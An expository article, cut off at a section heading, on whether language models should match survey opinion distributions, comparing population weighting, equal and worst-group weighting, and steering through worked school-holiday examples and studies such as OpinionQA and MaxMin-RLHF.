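# Whether matching survey opinion distributions is the right target for representing minorities

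## How a model's answers are compared with a survey

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Assistants like ChatGPT run on such models, and people ask them questions that have no correct answer, such as whether the death penalty is just or how strict gun laws should be. To find out whose views the answers resemble, researchers ask the model questions from an opinion survey and compare its opinion distribution with that of the surveyed population. An opinion distribution is the share of a population, or of a model's answers, that falls on each answer option of a question.

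Distribution matching, which the literature also calls distributional pluralism, means making a model's distribution of opinions equal that of a stated population, or judging the model by that standard. It is appealing because a good survey reaches people of every sort, and a model that matched it would favour nobody's views beyond their actual share. Whether it serves minorities is harder to say, because that depends on how the survey combines people's answers, whom it reached and what it asked, and on how researchers obtain a distribution from the model.

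### What an opinion survey supplies

A survey provides a list of questions, a fixed set of answer options for each, the answers given, and facts about the respondents such as age, religion and party. It also provides a weight for each respondent, because no survey's sample matches the population perfectly.

Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2025) describes how Pew weights its standing pool of randomly selected US adults, who answer its questionnaires several times over the years. For the round of February and March 2025, Pew invited 5,737 of them and 5,123 answered. Each panelist starts with a base weight that reflects the chance of being recruited into the panel. Pew then adjusts the weights until the weighted panel matches known figures for the adult population on age, education, race, religious affiliation, party and several other traits. Once the answers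 are in, Pew calibrates the weights again, so that if too few young men answered, each one who did counts for more. It then trims the most extreme weights.

The weights also correct for Pew's deliberate oversampling. In the same round, Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel so that it could measure their opinions more precisely. It then weighted their answers so that the group counted in the national results according to its share of the population.

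This kind of respondent weight corrects a sample, whereas a population weight is a group's share of the whole population and is used to combine the distributions of several groups into one. A corrected survey result is still an estimate. Pew puts the margin of sampling error at 1.5 percentage points for the full sample and 4.1 points for the 760 respondents under 30.

### From survey to test: OpinionQA

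In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a test for language models, from fifteen rounds of the Pew panel. The rounds date from 2017 to 2021 and had about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents each. The test has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics including guns, privacy, race, family life and trust in science. The researchers edited the questions as little as they could. They reworded those that relied on an earlier question so that each could stand alone, and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

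On the human side the calculation is a weighted count. Write F(h, q) for the answer of respondent h to question q, and w_h for that respondent's weight, with all weights summing to 1. The opinion distribution of a set of respondents H is then

D_H(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q), summed over every h in H,

which gives each option the combined weight of the people who chose it. Santurkar and colleagues compute this once for all respondents and once for each of 60 US groups. The groups come from twelve traits, among them region, age, income, marital status, political ideology and religion, and they overlap: a widowed Hindu over 65 belongs to at least three. Some are small, such as Mormons, Buddhists and Orthodox Christians.

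To get a model's distribution of answers, the researchers give it the question, the lettered options, and the word "Answer:". They take the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token, ignore every other continuation, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. One of their examples asks how much the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes to gun violence. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, prompted to answer as a Democrat, gave the four letters log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiated and rescaled, these are about 0.55 for "A great deal", 0.45 for "A fair amount", and almost zero for "Not too much" and "Not at all". A single prompt gives the whole distribution, so the researchers don't have to ask the model the same question many times.

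When the prompt contains only the question, the comparison measures representativeness, or how closely a model's default opinion distribution matches that of a population or group. When the prompt also describes a group, the comparison measures how well the model can take on that group's views. Santurkar and colleagues found that adding such a description brought models' answers only modestly closer to the group's. Without it, the opinions of all nine models they tested, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, were further from those of the US population than any of the 60 groups' opinions were. Those models are long out of date, but the method of testing them is still current.

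### The alignment score

A simple measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no answers. Its weakness is that it ignores the order that survey options usually have. Suppose every respondent answers "A great deal" to the gun question, while one model puts all its probability on "A fair amount" and another puts all of it on "Not at all". The first model is closer to the public, but the total variation distance is 1 for both because neither puts any probability on "A great deal".

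Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance (WD). They number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving probability costs more the further it has to travel. In the gun example the first model is one step away and the second is three. The alignment score rescales this distance and averages it over a set of questions Q:

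A = average over the questions in Q of 1 − WD / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, excluding "Refused". The greatest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when every respondent picks one end of the scale and the model picks the other. A perfect match scores 1. With four options, the first model scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and the second scores 0.

Suppose, in a less extreme case with invented figures, that people's answers are split 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.15 / 0.05 across four options and a model's are split 0.90 / 0.10 / 0 / 0. On a numbered scale, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. After the first three options, these totals are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 for the people and 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00 for the model. The distance is therefore 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.65, and the score is 1 − 0.65/3, or about 0.78.

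Ordering the answer options requires some judgment calls. Refusing to answer has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all", so the researchers compare refusal rates separately. A hedge such as "Neither good nor bad" goes in the middle, at 1.5 if "Very good" is 1 and "Very bad" is 2. Numbering the options also treats every step between them as equal, though respondents may not see them that way.

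Because the alignment score is an average over questions, a model that scored 0 on ten of the 1,498 questions and matched perfectly on the rest would still score above 0.99. A score such as 0.8 is also hard to interpret without a comparison, so Santurkar and colleagues report how well pairs of human groups align with each other. Most of their models agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change.

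### How the model's distribution is read

Methods for surveying language models are newer and much less reliable than methods for polling people, which pollsters have refined over decades. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) applied the OpinionQA procedure to 43 models, using 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers topics such as schooling, health insurance and income. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orderings of the options to cancel such biases, models trained only to predict text gave every option close to equal probability, whatever the question. Such a model will look most similar to the group whose answers are most evenly spread. The researchers found the same pattern in opinion surveys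 and concluded that it often explains which groups a model appears to represent.

Santurkar and colleagues had shuffled the answer options in their own tests. Scores fell slightly, but the ranking of models and the groups they aligned with stayed largely the same. This addresses the worry about option order better than the worry about flatness, because a stable ranking can still reflect how evenly a group's answers are spread.

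A further difficulty is that the result depends on how the distribution is obtained from the model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares next-token probabilities with two alternatives: having the model write out a run of 30 answers, and asking it to state the percentages directly. In a test with a biased coin, the next-token probabilities for heads and tails were badly wrong even when the prompt gave the exact bias, while the other two methods came much closer. On questions of opinion and taste, with GPT-4 prompted to answer for a given group, the average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.550 for next-token probabilities, 0.278 for the run of answers and 0.229 for stated percentages. Spreading probability equally over the options gives 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than a uniform guess by the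 first method and clearly better by the other two.

Stated percentages also have a drawback. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) still uses the alignment score, applying it to three open models and the 66 countries and regions of the World Values Survey. When the models were prompted to answer as a typical member of each country, stated percentages scored between 0.843 and 0.875, against 0.765 to 0.804 for next-token probabilities. But the two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of the questions. The higher score measures how well a model can report a country's opinions, and someone who asks the same model for a single answer may well get a different one from the answer its percentages rank highest.

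Flat answers can also make alignment scores misleading. When Liu and colleagues named no country in the prompt, the stated percentages of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, ranked Mongolia second of the 66 countries, level with the United States and other Western countries, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. They attribute this to Mongolian respondents spreading their answers almost evenly over the options. They do not rule out that the model's opinions really are close to Mongolian ones, but the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two possibilities. It is worth checking how well an even spread would score with a group before taking a model's high alignment score as a sign that it represents that group.

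### Matching, steering and covering

Even if all of that were fixed and the alignment score measured exactly what it should, it would still only measure the distance between a model's answers and the survey's, and someone would have to argue that this distance should be zero. Santurkar and colleagues offer OpinionQA as a probe to help developers and users spot failures of representation, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that reproduced American opinion exactly would also reproduce American prejudices. Close alignment with some groups is undesirable for the same reason (their example is matching racist views), and alignment with every group at once is impossible, since no single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They also leave open whether results from multiple-choice questions carry over to ordinary conversation.

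If matching is not obviously the goal, there should be alternatives to weigh it against. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three targets for a model that is meant to serve people who disagree:

- **Distribution matching.** For any given question, the model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is. Representativeness, as OpinionQA measures it, is the degree to which a model does this unprompted.
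- **Steerability.** When told to answer from a particular outlook, such as that of a group, a value or a school of thought, the model gives an answer that faithfully reflects it. The literature also calls this steerable pluralism.
- **Coverage.** The model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question, in one response or a set of responses. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it, and developers may add limits of their own, for safety for instance. The literature's name is Overton pluralism, after the term in political science for the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

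Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. A model that matches the distribution gives those answers in those proportions. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, follows that priority coherently. A model that aims at coverage lays out all three positions, and neither it nor the steerable model aims to match the proportions.

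Wu and Bodhwani also separate the target from the people whose judgments define success, who may be a whole population, a country or a subgroup. An instruction to match the distribution is incomplete unless it names the population. A model that matches the opinions of all US adults may be far from matching those of Hindu Americans, or the reverse.

### What counts as a minority

International law has no agreed definition of "minority". The United Nations' *Minority Rights* (2010), a guide from its human rights office, quotes one that Francesco Capotorti, a UN special rapporteur, offered in 1977. He defined a minority as a group that is smaller than the rest of a state's population and in a non-dominant position. Its members are nationals of the state, differ from the rest of the population in ethnicity, religion or language, and show a sense of solidarity in preserving those differences.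 This definition requires both small size and lack of power, but the guide notes that Black South Africans under apartheid were in a non-dominant position even though they were the numerical majority.

People who worry about minorities may mean any of three things, which a comparison with survey data needs to distinguish. A small group is a small share of the population. A minority opinion is an answer that few people give, whichever groups they belong to. A marginalized community has less power or voice than others, whatever its size. Black South Africans under apartheid, for example, were marginalized even though they far outnumbered the white population that ruled them. Majority and minority opinions can both occur within any group, whatever its size or power. A Hindu American may give the most common answer to a question about organic food, while a Protestant, who belongs to a much larger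 group, gives the rarest.

Survey data directly record two of these, the number of respondents who belong to a group and the number who chose an option. The formula for D_H(q) does not, however, include power.

### The school-holiday question

In a hypothetical country, 3% of people belong to a minority religion. A survey asks whether schools should close on that religion's holidays, and the possible answers are "yes", "excuse pupils on request" and "no".

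| | Population weight | Yes | Excuse pupils on request | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Minority | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Whole population | 1.00 | 0.118 | 0.3955 | 0.4865 |

The bottom row is calculated from the two above it. When groups do not overlap and together include everyone, the distribution of the whole is the sum of the group distributions, each multiplied by its population weight, as Wu and Bodhwani set out. For "yes" that is 0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.118, and the other two columns are calculated the same way.

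The options are ordered from most to least accommodation, so the alignment score applies, with N = 3 and a maximum distance of 2. The shares are exact, whereas those from a real survey would have sampling error. The minority is small by construction, but the table does not include the facts about the country needed to determine whether it is also a marginalized community.

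## What population weighting does to small groups

The weighted sum in the bottom row of the school-holiday table works for any number of groups. If D_g(q) is the opinion distribution of group g on question q, and w_g is the group's population weight, the distribution of the whole population is

D(q) = Σ w_g D_g(q), summed over every group g.

Applied to overlapping groups such as OpinionQA's, the formula would count some people more than once.

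A developer who wants a model to match the population is targeting D(q). A group affects D(q) only through its distribution multiplied by its weight, so a group with a small weight has little effect on D(q), whatever its members think.

### The cost of leaving a group out

Take one group with opinion distribution G and weight w, and let R be the distribution of everyone else. The population's distribution is then

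D = wG + (1 − w)R.

Suppose a model ignores the group and copies R. Its error on each answer option is

D − R = wG + (1 − w)R − R = w(G − R).

Every error contains the factor w, so it comes out in front of the total variation distance:

TV(D, R) = w × TV(G, R).

Leaving a group out of an opinion distribution produces an error equal to the group's share of the population, w, times the total variation distance between its answers and everyone else's. That distance is at most 1, so the error is at most w, even if the group shares no answers with the rest of the population.

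In the school-holiday example, the majority and the minority are 0.6 apart, but a model that copies the majority is only 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018 from the population. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 when the true share is 0.118, a gap barely larger than the sampling error in Pew's full sample.

The alignment score behaves the same way, because the gaps between running totals shrink by the same factor. The gaps between majority and minority are 0.60 and 0.45, which add up to a Wasserstein distance of 1.05. Multiplying this by 0.03 and dividing by the maximum of 2 gives about 0.016, so the model that copies the majority has an alignment score of 0.984 with the population. Its score with the minority is 1 − 1.05/2 = 0.475. Averaging over a questionnaire shrinks the error further. If the groups differed this much on one question in twenty and agreed on the rest, copying the majority would lower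 the average score by less than 0.001.

A developer might conclude that the remedy is to match the population more exactly. The same algebra, done from the group's side, shows how little that would help:

TV(D, G) = (1 − w) × TV(G, R).

A model that matches the population perfectly is still at a distance of 0.97 × 0.6 = 0.582 from the minority. Its alignment score with the minority is 0.491, only 0.016 higher than the 0.475 of a model that leaves the minority out altogether. Under population weighting, ignoring a small group barely lowers a model's overall score, but the larger problem is that the target itself is almost as far from the group as the majority is.

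### Errors that an overall distance hides

A model can match the population exactly and still be wrong about the groups within it. This can happen when a researcher prompts the model to answer for each group in turn and combines the results with the mixture formula. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size and two answers. In one group 80% of people choose A and in the other 20% do, but the model swaps the two percentages. Half the combined answers are A, as in the population, so the model's distance from the population is 0, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

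They offer this as a mathematical possibility and do not claim to have observed it. Errors can also cancel when the groups are unequal and the reversal is less neat. Suppose a model asked to answer as a member of the minority in the school-holiday example gives the majority's distribution. That is an error of 0.6 on a group with weight 0.03, so a shift of less than 0.02 in the model's answers for the majority can cancel it exactly. The smaller the group, the smaller the error elsewhere that can hide a large error about it. An accurate total is therefore very weak evidence that a model is accurate about a group that makes up 3% of the population.

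Rare answers can disappear in a similar way, whichever group gives them. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, respondents split 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 over three answers and a model predicts 0.7 / 0.3 / 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one respondent in ten chose. A prediction of 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 is also 0.1 away but keeps all three answers, so the distance alone doesn't show whether a model has dropped a minority opinion.

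The Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken from the people's distribution to the model's, becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. This makes it too blunt for most purposes, since it treats losing an answer chosen by one respondent in a thousand as seriously as losing one chosen by half. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting an overall distance and a separate check for missing answers, both broken down by group. The check is easy to run and would catch a model that gives everyone the same answer, which is the most complete way to lose minority opinions.

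### One answer for everyone

A model has to vary its answers to match a distribution. If 1,000 people ask a perfectly matched model whether schools should close on the minority's holidays, about 118 of them get "yes". If the model always gives the most common answer, all 1,000 get "no", and nobody gets "yes" or "excuse pupils on request", even though almost 40% of the population favours excusing pupils.

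Santurkar and colleagues found this kind of collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. Its approval of Joe Biden, for instance, was above 99%. OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

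The researchers sharpened the opinion distributions of several political groups, moving probability towards each group's most common answers, to see whose opinions the model had collapsed to. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates. Anyone who compared only the most common answers would have judged the model highly representative of Democrats, although it left out the Democrats who disagreed with most of the others.

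Training might have this effect because always giving the most common answer can match more people's views on average than answering in proportion. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its answer agrees with that of a person picked at random from the school-holiday population. If the model answers in proportion, it agrees with that person about 41% of the time (0.118² + 0.3955² + 0.4865²). If it always says "no", it agrees 49% of the time. But always saying "no" is worse for the minority, since only 5% of its members would hear their own view, compared with 21% with proportional answers.

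Later models still collapse onto a single answer, at least when researchers ask them for one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) mainly tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When they told it to choose between two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it gave the more likely one in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the probabilities, it gave only the other answer.

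They then turned to OpinionQA, using personas, short descriptions of an imaginary respondent's race, sex, age, education, income and party. They asked each of five personas 20 questions, each 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of these persona–question pairs. A real respondent would probably repeat an answer too, but a persona with six traits stands for many people who disagree with one another, and in those cases the model gave them all one opinion.

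This effect left the pooled answers far from the Pew distribution, with an average total variation distance of 0.46 over 100 questions with 100 personas each. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to state the population's percentages, the distance fell to 0.22, much as Meister and colleagues had found. GPT-4o evidently had better information about the spread of opinion than its individual answers reflected. Using the traits of actual Pew respondents did not improve the pooled answers, but shuffling the options and rewording the question from call to call reduced the distance to 0.36.

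Jang and colleagues traced part of the problem to instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave several open models the task of sampling from stated distributions and compared versions with and without this training:

| Model family | Mean distance from the stated distribution, before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
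| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's developers describe a process without RLHF, so RLHF cannot be the only cause. The researchers suspect that rewarding single answers encourages collapse. They propose rewarding whole sets of answers instead, but have not tried it.

Newer models are not clearly less prone to collapsing onto one answer. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, requests such as "Name a tree" and ran each request eight times. The models answered "oak" to the tree request 95% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' pooled answers were more concentrated than people's. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families became more conformist across releases, while the fifth generation of Claude became less so. This is only indirect evidence about surveys, because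 naming a tree does not express an opinion, but it shows that collapse can occur even where no answer is controversial and developers have no reason to discourage any of them.

Other results suggest that simulated surveys lose less variety, and that the loss is not entirely due to language models. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that language models' predicted answers had 0.67 to 0.85 times the variance of people's answers. The figure was 0.72 for a random forest, an older prediction method that combines many decision trees. Any method that guesses a person's answer from a few facts will tend towards the average. The loss of variance was slight on partisan questions and severe on questions of personal judgment.

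In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a model prompted with personas for ten groups gave only one response on 6 to 17 of 193 questions, depending on the group. Versions fine-tuned for each group did so on at most 7. These figures describe variety across simulated people, whereas the 57% in Jang and colleagues' test describes repeated calls for the same persona. A model that gives each persona a fixed answer can still produce some variety overall because the personas differ, but it loses disagreement among people who share the same traits, including within a minority.

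### Majority votes in the training data

Developers can also remove minority opinions before training starts. When several people rate the same response and disagree, developers commonly keep the majority's rating and discard the rest. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the resulting model in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*.

In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity and four other qualities, for 27,375 ratings in all. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs, and on any given quality they disagreed about roughly 85% of the pairs.

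The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' output. These are the average changes relative to models without fine-tuning:

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
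| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Kept only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of the differences between methods may come from the amount of training data. Keeping only unanimous pairs must have discarded most of the data, so its poor result is hard to interpret. But averaging leaves one rating per pair, just as majority voting does, and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 but the average rounds to 2, so averaging preserves some of the dissenter's influence.

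This is good evidence against majority voting, but it doesn't show that the models represented minorities better. The outcome was toxicity as scored by another model, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The dissenting raters held minority opinions about particular responses and may not have belonged to small groups. The study also covered only two countries and included few conservatives, older people or gender minorities.

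Keeping every rating is also a form of proportional weighting, because each rating counts once. The experiment therefore supports proportional weighting over winner-takes-all, but it provides no evidence on whether small groups should get more than their proportional share.

### The case for proportional weights

Counting people equally is a serious principle, and population weighting follows it by giving every resident of the hypothetical country the same influence on the distribution. To give the minority half the total weight, a developer would have to count each of its members as heavily as about 32 members of the majority (0.97 / 0.03). Someone could care about minorities and still object to that because they think nobody's opinion should count for more on account of their religion.

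Distribution matching is hard to dispute as a target for forecasts. An education ministry that wants to know how many people support closing schools needs the figure of 11.8%, and a model's estimate of 40% would mislead it. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distribution matching for uses like this, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before giving it to people. Minorities also benefit from accurate forecasts, because a campaign for school holidays will plan badly if it overestimates its support.

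The principle is harder to apply to an assistant that answers people one at a time. If the assistant answers in proportion to the opinion distribution, a member of the majority hears their own view 41% of the time and a member of the minority 21% of the time, even though everyone counts equally in the distribution. A list of statements could reserve a share of its entries for each group, but a single answer can't be divided that way.

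A defender of proportional weights can reply that this inequality does not depend on group membership. Anyone who answers "yes" hears "yes" from the model 11.8% of the time, including the 10% of the majority who give that answer. A proportional model, by definition, seldom expresses unpopular opinions, so on this view the minority group has no complaint beyond that of any person with an unpopular opinion. The strength of this reply depends on whether a group can have a claim to representation that its members do not have as individuals, which the mixture formula cannot settle.

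A proportional model also repeats the population's prejudices in proportion. If a third of the majority were prejudiced against the minority, about 32% of the model's answers would express that prejudice, while only 3% would represent the minority's own opinions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. That would help, but the model would no longer strictly match the population, and someone would have to decide which answers to exclude.

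### Equal weights

An alternative is to give each group the same weight. In the school-holiday example, weighting each group at 0.5 gives the model a distribution of 0.40 / 0.325 / 0.275, which is 0.3 from each group's distribution.

Another approach, worst-group optimization, is to make the model as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst. If the measure is total variation distance, the even mixture is again an optimal choice. The groups are 0.6 apart, so no single distribution can be less than 0.3 from both, and the even mixture (0.40 / 0.325 / 0.275) reaches that limit. Any distribution with 40% "yes" and between 25% and 40% for excusing pupils would do equally well, but the even mixture is a natural choice.

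For the minority, this is a large improvement on 0.582, but the result no longer describes the country. The model is 0.282 from the population and gives "yes" more than three times as often as people do. Wu and Bodhwani accept that a tool for public deliberation might emphasize neglected views on purpose, and ask developers to say whether a system estimates the human distribution or transforms it. Without such a statement, users could easily mistake 40% for the level of public support.

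Equal weights also depend on who draws up the list of groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence although nobody's opinion has changed. In the example, suppose the minority religion has two denominations whose members think alike, or that the majority lives in three regions whose residents do. Listing them separately changes the result considerably:

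| Weighting | Yes | Excuse pupils on request | No | Distance from population | Distance from majority | Distance from minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights | 0.118 | 0.3955 | 0.4865 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.582 |
| Equal weights, two groups | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.282 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights, minority listed as two denominations | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.382 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
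| Equal weights, majority listed as three regions | 0.25 | 0.3625 | 0.3875 | 0.132 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Under equal weights, the share of "yes" ranges from 25% to 50% depending only on how someone divides people into groups, even though their opinions stay the same. Population weights avoid this problem because splitting a group also splits its weight. This is an advantage when interested parties help choose the groups.

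### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method based on worst-group optimization. It starts from the observation that ordinary RLHF contains the mixture formula. If several groups of raters compare the same two responses, the overall share who prefer one of them is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by each group's proportion of the raters. A single reward model learns this average, and the language model is then trained to maximize the reward model's scores.

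They prove that the resulting model must fall short of the best model for a given group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. This has the same form as the distance (1 − w) × TV(G, R) between a group and its population. The factor 1 − η is 0.80 for a group with a fifth of the raters, 0.97 for one with 3% and 0.99 for one with 1%. For small groups, the bound therefore depends little on the group's exact size and mostly on how much its preferences differ from other people's.

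In one experiment the researchers had GPT-4 play the part of two groups of raters with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on their choices and changed the ratio between the groups. The figures show how often the reward model correctly predicted which response a rater would prefer:

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
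| 1 : 1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6 : 1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Random guessing would give 0.5, so a two-to-one ratio was enough to make the reward model useless for the minority. An average weighted by group size would not reveal this. Weighted by the ratio of raters, accuracy is 0.686 in the top row and 0.689 in the bottom row, although accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.420.

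MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model with several. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Raters don't have to state which group they belong to, but the developer has to decide how many groups to look for. At each step of training the language model, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to increase that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *MPO* (2025), a later paper on combining preferences, relates this to ordinary weighted training, except that the weights are chosen to minimise the weighted total reward instead of being fixed in advance, which puts all the weight on the worst-served group.

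Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's responses to the original's. With a single reward model and a majority ten times the size of the minority, the minority preferred the trained model only 45% to 46% of the time, so training had made the model slightly worse for them. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority preferred the trained model 56% to 60% of the time. The majority did about as well under both methods.

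These tests are not enough to establish that helping a minority leaves the majority no worse off. GPT-4 acted as both the raters and the judge, and there were only 50 test prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both, while ordinary RLHF produced positive ones that were too long. Those two preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when preferences conflict, as when groups disagree about whether a school should close for a holiday.

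When preferences do conflict, the result depends on how the developer defines a group's reward. In the school-holiday example, if the reward is the chance that a member of the group hears their own answer, and the penalty for straying is ignored, the worse-off group does best when the model says "yes" 20% of the time and "excuse pupils on request" the other 80%. Both groups then have a 34% chance. The model never says "no", although that is the most common answer in the country. Worst-group training of this kind favors compromise answers and can eliminate a majority opinion as completely as collapse does a minority one.

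Worst-group optimization is less sensitive than equal weighting to how people are divided up, because listing two like-minded denominations separately leaves the worst-served group no worse off. But the result can change when people with more extreme views are listed separately. Suppose a third of the minority, or 1% of the population, belongs to a denomination whose members all answer "yes". If that denomination is its own group, its distance from the majority is 0.9, and the model can stay within 0.45 of both only by saying "yes" 55% of the time. The denomination would account for one percentage point of the answers under population weights, but under worst-group optimization it and the majority alone determine the share of "yes", and the opinions of the rest of the minority (2% of the population) have no effect.

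## Steering a model to a group's own views

The two groups in the school-holiday example are 0.6 apart, so any single distribution is at least 0.3 from one of them. Steering avoids this limit by giving each group its own target. When someone names a group, the model should give that group's opinion distribution, D_g(q). An ideal model would answer "yes" 70% of the time when steered to the minority and 10% of the time when steered to the majority, matching both groups exactly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model can be highly steerable towards several groups that disagree with one another. The targets don't depend on population weights, so a group that makes up 3% of the country can have as accurate a target as one that makes up 97%.

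All of this assumes that a model can give a named group's real opinions, which researchers have tested with several methods of steering.

### Methods of steering

The simplest method is to put a group label in the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tried presenting the label as the answer to an earlier survey question, presenting it as a short self-description, and telling the model to pretend to be a member of the group. Personas add details such as age, work and habits, and researchers usually pool the answers from many personas.

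A prompt can also contain real answers from the group. Meister and colleagues gave models the group's true distributions on the five survey questions most similar to the one the models had to answer. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a model write one persona per real individual from records such as survey answers or shopping histories.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The training data can be survey responses or text that members of the group wrote. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled SubPOP, a survey dataset with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 group-response pairs. OpinionGPT, the fine-tuned model in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, was trained on text from Reddit forums where people answer questions as Germans, conservatives, women and so on.

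Steering with a label requires no data about the group, but the other methods can require a lot. This is a problem for small groups because surveys reach few of their members.

### The test of fidelity

A model that changes its answers when someone names a group has responded to the name, but it may have moved in the wrong direction. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model with the group's real answers before and after steering:

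Δ_g = D(default, group g) − D(steered, group g)

D is any measure of distance between distributions. If Δ_g is positive, steering has brought the model closer to the group. The table applies this to the school-holiday question, using total variation distance and a default model that matches the whole population. The steered answers are invented.

| Model's answers for the minority | Yes | Excuse pupils on request | No | Distance moved from default | Distance left to the minority | Δ_g |
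|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.118 | 0.3955 | 0.4865 | 0 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Fairly accurate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.482 | 0.10 | 0.482 |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.882 | 0.30 | 0.282 |
| Wrong direction | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.314 | 0.75 | −0.168 |

The model that always says "yes" changes its answers the most, but it never represents the 30% of the minority who answer something else. Anyone who judged steering by how much the answers changed would prefer it to the accurate model.

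Δ_g also depends on the default. A model with a poor default can improve a lot and still be far from the group, so the remaining distance is worth reporting too. Wu and Bodhwani add that the improvement should hold when the prompt is reworded, and that a test should include questions on which groups hardly differ. A faithful model gives nearly the same answers for every group on those questions, so any large differences come from the model rather than from the groups.

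### How much a label helps

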